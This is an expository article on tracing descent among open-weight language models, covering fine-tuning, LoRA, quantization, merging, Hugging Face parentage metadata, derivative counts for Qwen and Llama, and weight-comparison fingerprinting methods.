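# Lineage tracing and common ancestry among open-weight AI models

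## How one released model descends from another

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and alter. Many people publish altered versions, and hundreds of thousands of the models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, began as somebody else's model. Lineage tracing means working out which model came from which, and by what steps. It helps show which licence terms may bind a model, which faults and biases it may have inherited, and how many separate models exist.

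### Weights and pretraining

Given a stretch of text, a language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The model's architecture is the sequence of operations it uses to do this, and its weights are the numbers used in those operations. A "7B" model has about seven billion weights, most of them arranged in large matrices. Two models can have identical architectures but unrelated weights.

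Pretraining sets the values of a model's weights. The developer starts from random numbers, runs the model over a very large body of text, and after each batch shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the real next token more probable. After trillions of tokens, the result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Shorter training runs, together called post-training, then turn it into one.

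Most of the computing goes into pretraining. In an unusually full account, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI took about 56 days to train on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, including about 47 days for pretraining and its follow-up stages. At $2 per chip-hour, the full run comes to $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the recipe. The model in *EngGPT2* (2026) cost less, about €500,000, and used roughly 235,000 of its 250,000 GPU-hours for pretraining and about 4,000 for post-training. Pretraining also uses far more data. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports that the small model SmolLM3 used 8 trillion tokens in pretraining and 37.5 billion in post-training, a ratio of more than 200 to 1.

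Developers who start from a downloaded base model avoid the cost of pretraining, which is why so few pretrain their own. The saving varies, since post-training can also be expensive; Olmo's took nine days on the full cluster. Almost anyone can afford to pretrain a very small model. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports building a Turkish model with 151 million parameters from scratch for about $286. Pretraining a base model near the top of the open-weight range takes far more compute, since the larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens.

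### What each operation does to the weights

Hugging Face's metadata distinguish four kinds of derivative. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, counted 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters, 124,908 quantized copies and 14,455 merges in February 2026. Continued pretraining has no label of its own and falls under fine-tuning, though the two have different aims.

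Continued pretraining resumes the original training procedure from finished weights, usually on text of one kind, and can change every weight. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), an early comparison of training methods, includes runs of 20 billion tokens of code. Whether continued pretraining produces a derivative depends on who does it. Before release, the Olmo team followed its main run with 100 billion tokens of selected material and then a stage of long documents, and it calls the result a base model. If an outsider did the same to downloaded weights, the result would be a derivative of the downloaded model.

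Full fine-tuning also trains every weight, but on examples of the behaviour the developer wants, such as questions with good answers. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) write the parent's weights as Φ₀ and the child's as Φ₀ + ΔΦ. The difference ΔΦ, known as a task vector in research on model merging, has as many entries as the model has weights, but the changes are mostly modest. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) broke each weight matrix down into its singular vectors, the directions along which it stretches its input. In the fully fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 7B, the directions with the strongest stretching stayed close to the parent's.

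A full-size ΔΦ for every task is costly to train and store, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is Hu and colleagues' remedy. The developer freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains only a correction, which has to be the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, the rank, is small. (A constant usually scales BA, which does not affect the count.) For one matrix of 4096 by 4096 and r = 16:

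- full fine-tuning trains 4096 × 4096 = 16,777,216 numbers;
- LoRA trains 4096 × 16 + 16 × 4096 = 131,072 numbers.

That is 1/128, or about 0.8%. The saving shrinks linearly as r grows and reaches zero at r = 2,048. Training starts with B at zero, so the child is identical to its parent before the first step.

The developer can publish A and B alone, as a small file that works only with the right parent. For the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, Hu and colleagues cut the file for each task from 350 GB to 35 MB, with r = 4 and only some of the matrices adapted. The developer can instead add BA to W₀ and publish the result, which looks like an ordinary full-size model. People call this "merging" the adapter, although the resulting model has only one parent.

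Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) point out in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* that a child made with a rank-r adapter differs from its base by a matrix of rank at most r in each layer, and that two such siblings differ by a matrix of rank at most r₁ + r₂. Shuttleworth and colleagues found that low-rank tuning also left strong new directions in the tuned matrices that resemble none of the parent's. Full fine-tuning almost never produced these directions, and their LoRA model for mathematics at r = 2,048 lacked them too.

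In practice, rounding can add noise to the difference between a child model's weights and its base's. *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026) describes merging a series of adapters into one model. At each stage, the developers trained an adapter on a 4-bit copy of the model, converted that copy back to 16 bits to add the adapter, saved the result in 16-bit form, and rounded it to 4 bits again when they loaded it for the next stage. Each cycle introduced a rounding error of about 0.1 to 0.3%. Subtracting the published base from such a child would give the adapters plus rounding noise, and there is no reason to expect that noise to be low in rank.

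An adapter often preserves more of the parent's behaviour than full fine-tuning does, but not always. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, after training on 20 billion tokens of code, a LoRA model with r = 256 scored 0.617 on the measure of retained general ability, and a fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545. After training on mathematics, the two scored almost the same, at 0.616 and 0.613, and Shuttleworth and colleagues found settings at which LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning.

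Quantization rounds a model's weights to lower precision, normally without any training. A 16-bit weight can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit weight only 16, usually with a scale factor shared by a block of weights, so a 7B model shrinks from about 14 GB to about 4 GB. The architecture stays the same and every weight stays close to its old value, but coarse rounding can still change what the model writes. The 8-bit copy of *ufakzeka-1* gave the same answers as the original on eight prompts, a very small check, while a 4-bit copy of an earlier checkpoint gave different ones. Low precision alone does not show that a model is a derivative, since DeepSeek trained part of DeepSeek-V4 for 4-bit storage before releasing it.

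Merging combines the weights of two or more models by arithmetic. In the simplest case the developer averages two fine-tunes of one base, matrix by matrix, which is the same as adding half of each task vector to the base:

W_merge = W_base + ½(W₁ − W_base) + ½(W₂ − W_base) = ½W₁ + ½W₂

The parents' shares in a merge need not be equal, and some popular methods refine the basic recipe. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves sign conflicts before adding the rest. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, observe that every mainstream method is linear or nearly linear within each matrix, so a merge remains roughly a weighted sum of its parents. Laboratories also merge models internally. The Olmo team, for example, ran two versions of one training stage in parallel and merged them, so even a base model can have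 a merge in its history.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek's team trained separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single student to produce next-token probabilities close to theirs. A developer who has access only to a teacher's text can still collect its answers and fine-tune a student on them. Neither method copies the teacher's weights into the student, so the student may have a different size and architecture, and its matrices need not resemble the teacher's.

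Studies of lineage tend to leave out distillation. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) instructed its annotators to record a model as derived only if it took another model's weights, not if it only shared an architecture or code. The developer of ufakzeka-1 published it in the standard format of Qwen3, a model family from Alibaba, but used no Qwen weights. The developer also spent $37 on calls to language models that generated and judged data. Under the paper's definition, ufakzeka-1 has no parent, even though other models' outputs helped shape it.

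A model can inherit its weights from one model and some of its behaviour from another. This happens when a developer downloads one company's base model and fine-tunes it on answers from another company's model. A lineage graph that follows weights will show only the link to the base model.

### Why the family tree is a graph

Take five models. Base is a pretrained model. One developer fine-tunes it on medical text to make Med, and another fine-tunes it on programs to make Code. Somebody rounds Med to 4 bits and uploads Med-4bit. Somebody else averages Med and Code to make Mix. With arrows from parent to child, the lineage graph reads:

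- Base → Med
- Base → Code
- Med → Med-4bit
- Med → Mix
- Code → Mix

Without Mix, the diagram would be a tree. Horwitz and colleagues define a model tree as a set of models with one root, in which every other model has exactly one parent, so a tree of five models has four arrows. This diagram has five arrows because Mix has two parents. Two routes lead from Base to Mix, so a habit that turns up in Mix cannot be traced along a single line of descent. A parent's weights still have to exist before anyone can make a child from them, so no chain of arrows leads back to its start. Mathematicians call this kind of diagram a directed acyclic graph.

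At least 27,008 of the recorded parent links between models, about 4% of the total, would have to be removed to leave a forest of separate trees. Wei and colleagues assembled 685,139 models and 682,785 parent links, which fall into 29,362 unconnected groups. If every group were a tree, there would be only 655,777 links.

Not all of those extra links come from averaging. In the same study, Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B appears as a merge of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a Google image encoder. The matrices of these two models are too different to average, so the link presumably means that Nvidia joined the models as components, which gives Eagle2.5-8B two parents in a different sense than averaging would.

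Much work on recovering lineage nevertheless assumes that lineages form trees, because trees are easier to reconstruct. The "Model Graph" of Horwitz and colleagues, for example, is a collection of separate trees with no merges. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) also assumes that no intermediate model is missing from the set. If the maker of Med had kept it private, Med-4bit would look like a direct child of Base, and the medical training and the rounding would appear as one step.

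### The biological vocabulary and its limits

Researchers borrow terms from biology to describe how models descend from one another. Horwitz and colleagues cite Darwin's tree of life as their motive, and *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) likens fine-tuning to asexual reproduction and merging to sexual reproduction. Inheritance is what a child model keeps because its training began from its parent's weights. Variation is the change that training, rounding or merging introduces. Selection occurs when some models attract users and further derivatives while most do not.

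How much a derived model inherits from its base model is partly an empirical question. *Inherited Weights* (Câmara, 2026) lists five things it can inherit: knowledge, the tokenizer (the fixed scheme that cuts text into tokens), cultural associations, memorised training text and the licence. The list is useful, but Câmara drew it from earlier studies without testing derived models for each item. Câmara also founded a company that develops its own language models.

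Variation is the first point at which the analogy with biological evolution fails. Mutations arise regardless of what an organism needs, whereas a developer chooses training data to produce a particular change, and many developers want the same one. Laufer and colleagues found that two fine-tunes of one parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which would not be expected from undirected mutation. They compared the models' descriptions, such as licence, language and task, and not their weights, so the result only shows a common direction in what developers declare.

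Parentage is also looser among models than among organisms. A merged model can have five parents as easily as two, and a distilled student can acquire behaviors from a model to which its weights are unrelated. Old models also remain available as parents. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still among the widely reused bases in the data of Wei and colleagues, and developers can continue to derive new models from exactly the same weights.

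Two models may therefore resemble each other because they share an ancestor, because they were trained on similar data, or because one was trained on the other's outputs. The first question is how to establish descent when the record is missing or disputed. The second is how much the models in a large family differ. A thousand models made by adding adapters to one base share nearly all their weights, but a small change in weights can greatly change behaviour, so the proportion of shared weights cannot by itself answer the second question.

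## What the public record of parentage shows and omits

Hugging Face records a model's parentage in a single metadata field, `base_model`, at the top of the model card, an optional documentation page supplied by the uploader. The field names the model's parent, or several parents for a merge. A second field gives the kind of derivative, and if the uploader omits it, Hugging Face infers the kind from the model's files. The site turns the `base_model` entry into a searchable tag, shows the parent on the child's page and lists the child among the parent's derivatives.

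Uploaders can leave the parent-model field blank, and Hugging Face does not check entries against the weights, so an entry may name the wrong model, or a grandparent instead of the direct parent. In the 2025 snapshot of 1.86 million models that Laufer and colleagues collected, about a third had no model card, while models with a recorded parent or child almost always had one. Software produces much of this documentation. About 30% of the derivatives' cards contained a phrase such as "automatically generated", which appeared in cards for fine-tunes and adapters but not for merges or quantized copies. Whether a model's parent is recorded may therefore depend as much on the developer's tools as on the developer's care.

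### Counting Qwen's derivatives

Qwen, the brand under which Alibaba has released more than 460 open models, has the most recorded derivatives. A Hugging Face report of August 2026, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number at 151,448. The report gives this as 2.6 times Meta's total and 4.7 times the number of Llama repositories, which works out at about 58,000 and 32,000. Google had 82,506. In November, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026) put the Qwen count at more than 170,000, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026). That increase of about 18,500 in roughly three and a half months is about 175 a day, close to the 180 to 210 a day that the August report gives for the first seven months of the year.

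Other counts from the same year differ by far more than growth could explain. Diario TI's *Qwen supera 3.000 millones de descargas* reports that in March, Hugging Face (2026) counted over 113,000 models that used Qwen as a base but over 200,000 repositories tagged with Qwen's name. In the week of the August report, Alibaba claimed more than 300,000 derivatives in an emailed statement, which Fortune (2026) printed without explaining how Alibaba had counted them. One guess is that Alibaba included models on other sites or counted by tag.

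At least part of the gap between 113,000 and 200,000 may arise because Hugging Face also tags models by architecture. A model can use Qwen's architecture without its weights, as *ufakzeka-1* does, so a count of tags would include models that do not descend from Qwen. A count of `base_model` entries could miss descendants if it followed only direct links, because someone who fine-tunes a fine-tune of Qwen may name only the immediate parent. The true number of descendants could therefore be above 113,000 but well below 200,000.

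The August ranking suggests that Hugging Face credits the immediate parent. Its third-largest source of derivatives, after Qwen and Google, is Unsloth, an account that mainly republishes other developers' models in quantized and ready-to-tune form. If the ranking uses one measure throughout, Unsloth is ahead of Meta, with more than 58,000 derivatives. A fine-tune of Unsloth's copy of a Qwen model has Qwen's weights but would count as an Unsloth derivative. According to the report, many of Unsloth's builds extend Qwen, so Qwen's count of 151,448 may be considerably too low.

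The figure of 151,448 also covers the whole Qwen brand, so it is not the number of models that share one set of ancestral weights. Alibaba pretrains Qwen models of several sizes and generations, and each separately pretrained model is the root of its own family. Laufer and colleagues, for instance, place Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B in different families because no recorded link joins them.

Many of these derivatives also involve no new training. The August report counted 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers, usually at reduced precision. Qwen published only 54 of them, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). If all of the conversions are among the 151,448 derivatives, they make up 19% of them. Quantized copies also make up 19% of all labelled derivatives in Wei and colleagues' counts for the whole site.

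### From Llama to Qwen

Qwen still ranks first under stricter counting rules. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks about 1,500 prominent language models released since ChatGPT. It counts a derivative only if its `base_model` tag names one of those models and it has more than five downloads, and it excludes conversions to GGUF and to MLX, a similar format for Apple computers. It then calculates each developer's share of the derivatives that appeared in a given month, so that a large stock of old models does not hide a recent change.

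| Base models from | Earlier share of new derivatives | February 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% in January 2024 | 69% |
| Meta (Llama) | 25% in November 2023, 44% in August 2024 | 11% |
| All Chinese developers | 10% in November 2023 | 70% |
| All European developers | 58% in January 2024 | 4% |

Europe's early lead came from two models by the French company Mistral. Meta then took the lead with Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July. Lambert and Brand regard Alibaba's release of Qwen 2.5 that September as the turning point. By February 2026, Qwen accounted for nearly all of the Chinese share.

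They also write that Qwen became the leading base as early as June 2024. This is doubtful, because they attribute that month's outlier mostly to spam that got past their download filter, and Meta's share peaked two months later. Qwen more likely took the lead after the release of Qwen 2.5. The 69% figure also needs some caution, since Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in the same month, and Lambert and Brand put Qwen's share at "40% or more" for the period from May 2025 to March 2026. The direction of the change is clear, however. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises a Stanford analysis which found that 63% of new fine-tunes in September 2025 had Chinese base models.

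Developers still use Llama as a parent. Meta and Google each kept about 10% of new derivatives over the last year of the data, despite releasing few models. According to The AI Wire's account of the August report, most American models above 100 billion parameters in 2026 started from Chinese ones, so counting models by the ancestor's country would give quite different results from counting them by the uploader's country.

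### Downloads, and who gets the credit for them

The number of derivatives does not show how many are used. The August report found that 85.6% of the 2.96 million models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and that about 44,000 models (1.5% of the total) accounted for 99.2% of all downloads.

Download counts are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same model every hour adds 24 downloads a day. No model from 2026 is among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of those 25 date from 2022. One small model for comparing sentences, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

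*Economies of Open Intelligence* removes some of this noise. Its team obtained Hugging Face's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025, counted at most one download per user per day, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. That left 851,000 of 1.88 million models and 97.6% of the downloads. Much of the analysis also excludes downloads of any model more than a year old. The team paid trained annotators to record details of the 200 most downloaded models of each week, including what each model derived from, because the site's metadata often lacks these details. These 2,875 models account for about half of all downloads.

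The study measures concentration in two ways. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index adds up the squares of the market shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The HHI equals 1 if one model or developer has every download, and it approaches 0 if many have small equal shares. The Gini coefficient measures how far the whole distribution is from equality, from 0 (all equal) towards 1 (one has everything). If a thousand models share all the downloads equally and a million others have none, the HHI is 0.001, which looks like near-perfect competition, but the Gini coefficient is 0.999. Similarly, almost all downloads on Hugging Face go to a tiny fraction of the models, but no single model dominates that fraction. Among models released between August 2024 and August 2025, the most popular, DeepSeek-R1, had 2.8% of the downloads, and the top ten together had about 13%.

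Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40 to 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. Downloads became less concentrated after the release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that many hobbyists adapted. The study suggests that DeepSeek and Qwen may be starting a new consolidation, though its data end in August 2025.

A large part of downloads now goes to accounts that repackage other developers' models. The account lmstudio-community, which mainly republishes well-known models in quantized form, received 16.4% of the downloads of models released between August 2024 and August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. Judging by their names, at least four of the ten most downloaded models released in that period are converted or repackaged copies, including 4-bit versions of a Llama and a Qwen model.

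Those downloads can be credited to either the repackager or the original developer, and *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts them both ways. Its "recursive" attribution credits a derivative's downloads to its base model. Even by that count, the share of downloads going to developers outside the top twenty rose from 20% to over 50%. But the method works only when the parent is known. If a quantized copy names no parent and the annotators did not check it, its downloads stay credited to whoever uploaded it, which makes the ecosystem look less concentrated than it is.

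The choice also changes the national totals. Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads for models released in the year to August 2025, counted by the uploader's country. Lambert and Brand count 1.15 billion downloads for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe from November 2023 to March 2026, which gives China about 56% of the three combined. The two shares cover different periods and different sets of models. The 17.1% is a share of downloads for models of every kind, including the 58% credited to unaffiliated users and online communities with no country assigned, while Lambert and Brand count only the main language models from known developers.

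### The shape of the recorded trees

Laufer and colleagues give IBM's granite-3.1, a language model with 146 recorded descendants, as a typical small example. Of its 18 direct children, 5 are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, and one has many more than the other. The tree covers five generations.

The larger pattern is also broad and shallow. To compare relatives of different degrees, Laufer and colleagues counted how often certain small structures occur among the fine-tuning links, leaving out adapters, quantized copies and merges. They found:

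- 191,072 pairs of parent and child;
- 40,922 pairs of grandparent and grandchild;
- 10,965 pairs of great-grandparent and great-grandchild.

Each fine-tune in this part of the data has one parent and so at most one grandparent, which lets us calculate the distribution of depth from the pairs. Of these fine-tunes, 150,150 (79%) are one step below a model with no recorded fine-tuning parent, 29,957 (16%) are two steps below, and fewer than 6% are three or more steps below.

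The same data contain 119,795,843 pairs of siblings, so a fine-tune has about 1,250 recorded siblings on average (twice the number of pairs divided by 191,072 fine-tunes). A few very popular parents account for this high average, and most parents have far fewer children. When all kinds of derivative are counted, FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had the most children.

Some lineages are much deeper, with a number of models nearly 40 generations below their root when all relations are included, although the calculation keeps only the first-named parent of each merge. Laufer and colleagues describe a whole tree by its structural virality, a measure from research on how posts spread online. It is the average number of steps between two members of the tree. If every derivative is a direct child of the root, the value stays just under 2 regardless of the tree's size. If n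 models form a single chain, it is (n + 1)/3, so a chain of 40 scores nearly 14. Most of the large families score low, as expected if developers usually start from the original release and seldom build on each other's work.

The ten largest families grew along S-curves, starting slowly, rising steeply and then levelling off. For the oldest models, the start of the curve is unreliable because Hugging Face gave every model uploaded before March 2022 the same creation date. A brand can keep growing after its individual families have levelled off. Qwen gained a steady 200 or so derivatives a day in 2026, which is compatible with every Qwen model following an S-curve, as long as Alibaba keeps releasing new roots.

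### What the missing links do to the counts

All of these shapes come from links somebody recorded, and most models have none. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face had no information about parentage, and newer figures suggest that the proportion has not improved. Wei and colleagues counted about 653,000 derivatives in February 2026. The site grew from 2.43 to 2.96 million models over the first part of the year, so these derivatives make up between 22 and 27% of it, or somewhat more if the count missed some.

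Some of the 60% of models without a recorded parent truly have none, because their developers trained them from scratch, often as small exercises. The record's completeness depends on how many such models there are, which nobody has measured. If 40% of models have a recorded parent and half of all models truly have no parent, the record covers 80% of the real derivatives (0.4 ÷ 0.5). If only a fifth have no parent, it covers half of them (0.4 ÷ 0.8).

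Missing links make deeper models harder to trace to their roots. If uploaders record each link independently with probability p, the chance of tracing a model to a root d steps above it is pᵈ. With p = 0.8, 80% of children, 64% of grandchildren and 51% of great-grandchildren can be traced. With p = 0.5, the figures are 50%, 25% and 13%. Real uploaders don't act independently, but some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, and it may partly explain why Laufer and colleagues' trees are shallow.

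In the five-model example from the previous section, suppose the maker of Med leaves the parent field blank. Base now has one recorded child, Code, instead of two. Med looks like a base model, and Med-4bit, whose uploader filled in the field correctly, traces back only to Med. Mix still traces back to Base, but only through Code. Base therefore has two recorded descendants instead of four. In a set of separate trees, each missing link also creates one false root, so the record shows too many families, some of them too small.

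Re-uploads can have the same effect on a larger scale. If somebody posts an exact copy of Base under a new name and lists no parent, every model that is fine-tuned from the copy and names it as the parent will appear to belong to a separate family from Base. The entries for those models are accurate, but they can't supply the missing link between the copy and Base.

Quantized copies, by contrast, inflate the count. A popular fine-tune may have a dozen, at different precisions and from different uploaders, so a family grows with its popularity even when nobody trains anything new. Lambert and Brand leave out the common conversion formats, which makes sense for counting. But this can make descent harder to trace, because some developers train on top of a quantized copy, and deleting that copy disconnects their models from the root. Laufer and colleagues found that quantized models seldom have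 children, but Unsloth's place in the August ranking shows that some repackaged models have a great many. It seems best to keep such copies in the graph as links and exclude them from the total.

Merges make it hard to define a family as a connected group of models. A single merge of a Llama fine-tune and a Mistral fine-tune joins the two families, and Laufer and colleagues expect that nearly all linked models could end up in one group as merges become more common. Family size therefore has to be measured by counting the descendants of a root model. A model merged from two families then counts in both, so the family sizes add up to more than the number of models.

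Comparisons between brands are safer than absolute counts, but only if uploaders fill in the field equally often for each brand. Laufer and colleagues warn that changes to the site's interface have altered what developers report over the years, which could affect the two brands differently because Llama's derivatives are on average older than Qwen's. If uploaders had logged 60% of Qwen's derivatives and 40% of Llama's, the recorded ratio of 4.7 would correspond to a true ratio of about 3.1. Qwen would still be well ahead, but the real difference in logging could be larger, smaller or reversed.

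The gaps are also not random, because a developer who has broken the parent's licence, or who wants to present a fine-tune as an original model, has a reason to leave the field blank. In the metadata, that blank looks the same as one left by a developer who forgot to fill it in or who trained the model from random initial weights, but examining the weights often reveals the difference.

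## Testing for a shared origin by comparing weights

Anyone can download two open-weight models and compare their weights without relying on the model cards. This can help show whether the models share an origin, because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while pretraining runs from different random starting weights end up far apart.

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers, often 32 of them in a 7B model. Each layer has an attention part, whose query, key, value and output matrices move information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which passes each token through several thousand hidden units. The order of the hidden units is arbitrary. Swapping two of them, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. So even if two pretraining runs on the same text learn similar features, nothing makes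 a feature in unit 17 of one model appear in unit 17 of the other. A fine-tune inherits its parent's ordering, so its matrices line up with the parent's entry by entry.

### The cosine between two sets of weights

The simplest test treats each model's weights as one long vector and computes the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a. The measure is 1 for identical weights and about 0 for unrelated directions. It comes from HuRef, a fingerprinting method that Zeng and colleagues published in 2024. According to Bin Adil and Aamir, HuRef showed that the direction of a base model's weights barely changes during ordinary fine-tuning.

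Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost in the Transformer*, measured a cosine of 0.9986 between Llama 2 7B and Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from it. If fine-tuning moves the weights at right angles to their original direction, a cosine of c means that the change is √(1/c² − 1) times as long as the original vector, or about 5% of its length for Vicuna. Much longer training changes the weights much more. For Llemma, a mathematics model that descends from Llama 2 through Code Llama, the cosine was 0.5052, so by the same formula the change is 1.7 times as long as the original vector. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, put Llemma's additional training at 750 billion tokens, or 37.5% of Llama 2's own training. Llemma's cosine is still far above what two unrelated models would normally give.

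Coarse quantization changes a model's weights about as much as light fine-tuning does. Bin Adil and Aamir measured a cosine similarity of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and its 4-bit copy, which corresponds to a change of roughly 6% in the weights. Cosine similarity alone may therefore not distinguish a quantized copy from a fine-tune. The same copy had a similarity of 0.003 to an unrelated model of the same shape.

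The two vectors need corresponding entries in the same positions. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Sheared-Llama 1.3B, which its developers made by cutting down Llama 2 7B, scored 0.0000, the same as Qwen2.5-7B, which is unrelated to Llama 2. A low cosine is therefore weak evidence of independence unless the matrices have the same shape.

### What unrelated models score

Whether a cosine counts as high depends on the values typical of unrelated models. For two independent vectors of 500,000 entries scattered around zero, the positive and negative products nearly cancel, and the cosine has a standard deviation of 1/√500,000, or about 0.0014. Even a cosine of 0.1 would therefore be overwhelming evidence against independence.

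Now take normalization vectors, which transformers use to rescale the inputs to each layer. Suppose that their entries have mean μ = 1 and standard deviation σ = 0.1, and that the two vectors are again independent. Practically every product is now positive, and the expected cosine is

μ² / (μ² + σ²) = 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99

Two unrelated models would have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because both vectors point roughly in the direction (1, 1, …, 1). Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine lowers the similarity to about zero.

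Measurements on real models can fall between these two cases. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a cosine of 0.089 between Llama 2 7B and OpenLLaMA, an independently trained reproduction of Llama, and 0.158 between Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. Zero-mean vectors with billions of entries would almost never give such values by chance. The measure may have included weights with a common offset, or separate training runs may produce some of the same structure. In either case, a score means little without a background distribution of scores from many unrelated pairs, measured in the same way.

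### Patterns across layers

Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, reduce each attention matrix to a single number, the standard deviation of its entries. For one kind of matrix, such as the query matrices, a model with L layers gives a curve:

S = (σ₁, σ₂, …, σ_L)

The method standardises each curve to mean 0 and variance 1. If the models have different depths, it stretches the shorter curve by linear interpolation. It then computes the correlation between the two models' curves for each of the query, key, value and output matrices.

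These curves can survive large changes to a model. Nvidia's Nemotron version of Llama 3.1 70B has almost the same curves as the original. The curves of Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B also closely resemble those of its parent, Qwen-1.8B, even though Alibaba converted the parent into a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward weights.

Background correlations are high, however. Among the twelve models that Yoon and colleagues compared, most pairs had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, and pairs within the Qwen brand ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Their disputed score of 0.927 for Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B is above these ranges, but twelve models give only 65 other pairs, and several of the models come from the same developer. Each curve also has only a few dozen points. The usual p-value for a correlation would overstate the evidence because it assumes the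 points are independent, and neighbouring layers tend to have similar values.

A matrix's spectrum contains more information than its standard deviation. The spectrum is the list of its singular values, which are the factors by which the matrix stretches its input along each of its singular vectors. Zhang, Xu and Zheng (2025), in *SELF*, use a standard result, Weyl's inequality, to explain why spectra survive fine-tuning. If training changes a matrix W by Δ, each singular value satisfies

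|σᵢ(W + Δ) − σᵢ(W)| ≤ ‖Δ‖₂

where ‖Δ‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change. A small change therefore can't move any singular value very far, and it moves the largest ones least in proportion to their size. Low-rank adapters are a possible exception, since they can add strong new directions, as Shuttleworth and colleagues found. A few new values in a list of hundreds or thousands should still leave most of the spectrum recognisable.

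GhostSpec, a method from Wang and colleagues, compares two models using the singular values of two matrix products in each layer: the query matrix times the transposed key matrix, and the value matrix times the output matrix. It drops the smallest singular values, rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1, and takes the mean squared difference between the models. If one model has more layers than the other, an alignment step matches layers between them. The final score runs from 0 to 1.

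Wang and colleagues tested GhostSpec on 55 pairs of models and report that it separated related from unrelated pairs better than the alternatives. Against Llama 2 7B, Llemma scored 0.9532 and Sheared-Llama 1.3B scored 0.8886, so GhostSpec detected a descendant that the plain cosine had missed entirely. The unrelated Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.0000, but OPT-6.7B, which Meta trained separately, scored 0.5025. A spectrum measures how strongly a matrix stretches its input but not in which directions, so two unrelated matrices can have spectra of similar shape.

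### Centred residual signatures

Thakur and Khoury keep the directions and remove a component that trained models have in common. Each part of a transformer layer adds its output to its own input, so the feed-forward part only has to learn a correction. If W_in is the matrix leading into the hidden units and W_out is the matrix leading out of them, the product

M = W_out W_in

is a square matrix with d rows and d columns, where d is the width of the model. Training tends to give this product an unusually strong component along the identity matrix I, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Thakur and Khoury found this component in six families of language models. It appears in independently trained models too, so it cannot show ancestry, and like the common mean of the normalization vectors it makes unrelated models look alike. The remedy is also the same, namely to subtract it:

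E = M − (tr(M)/d) I

Here tr(M) is the sum of M's diagonal entries. Thakur and Khoury scale each remainder E to length 1, pair the layers of the two models, and average the cosines between the paired remainders. In small models built like GPT-2, centring reduced the average similarity between independent models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

They trained eight such models, with about 30 million parameters each, and tested the method on three of them. They compared 21 pairs of a model and its own descendant, and 24 unrelated pairs. The lowest score for a descendant was 0.855, for a model with 70% of its weights set to zero, and the highest score for an unrelated model was 0.004. Three students distilled from the test models into fresh weights scored about 0.002, as expected of unrelated models. The plain cosine also separated the two groups perfectly, so the more elaborate method has no clear advantage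 when nobody has disguised the models.

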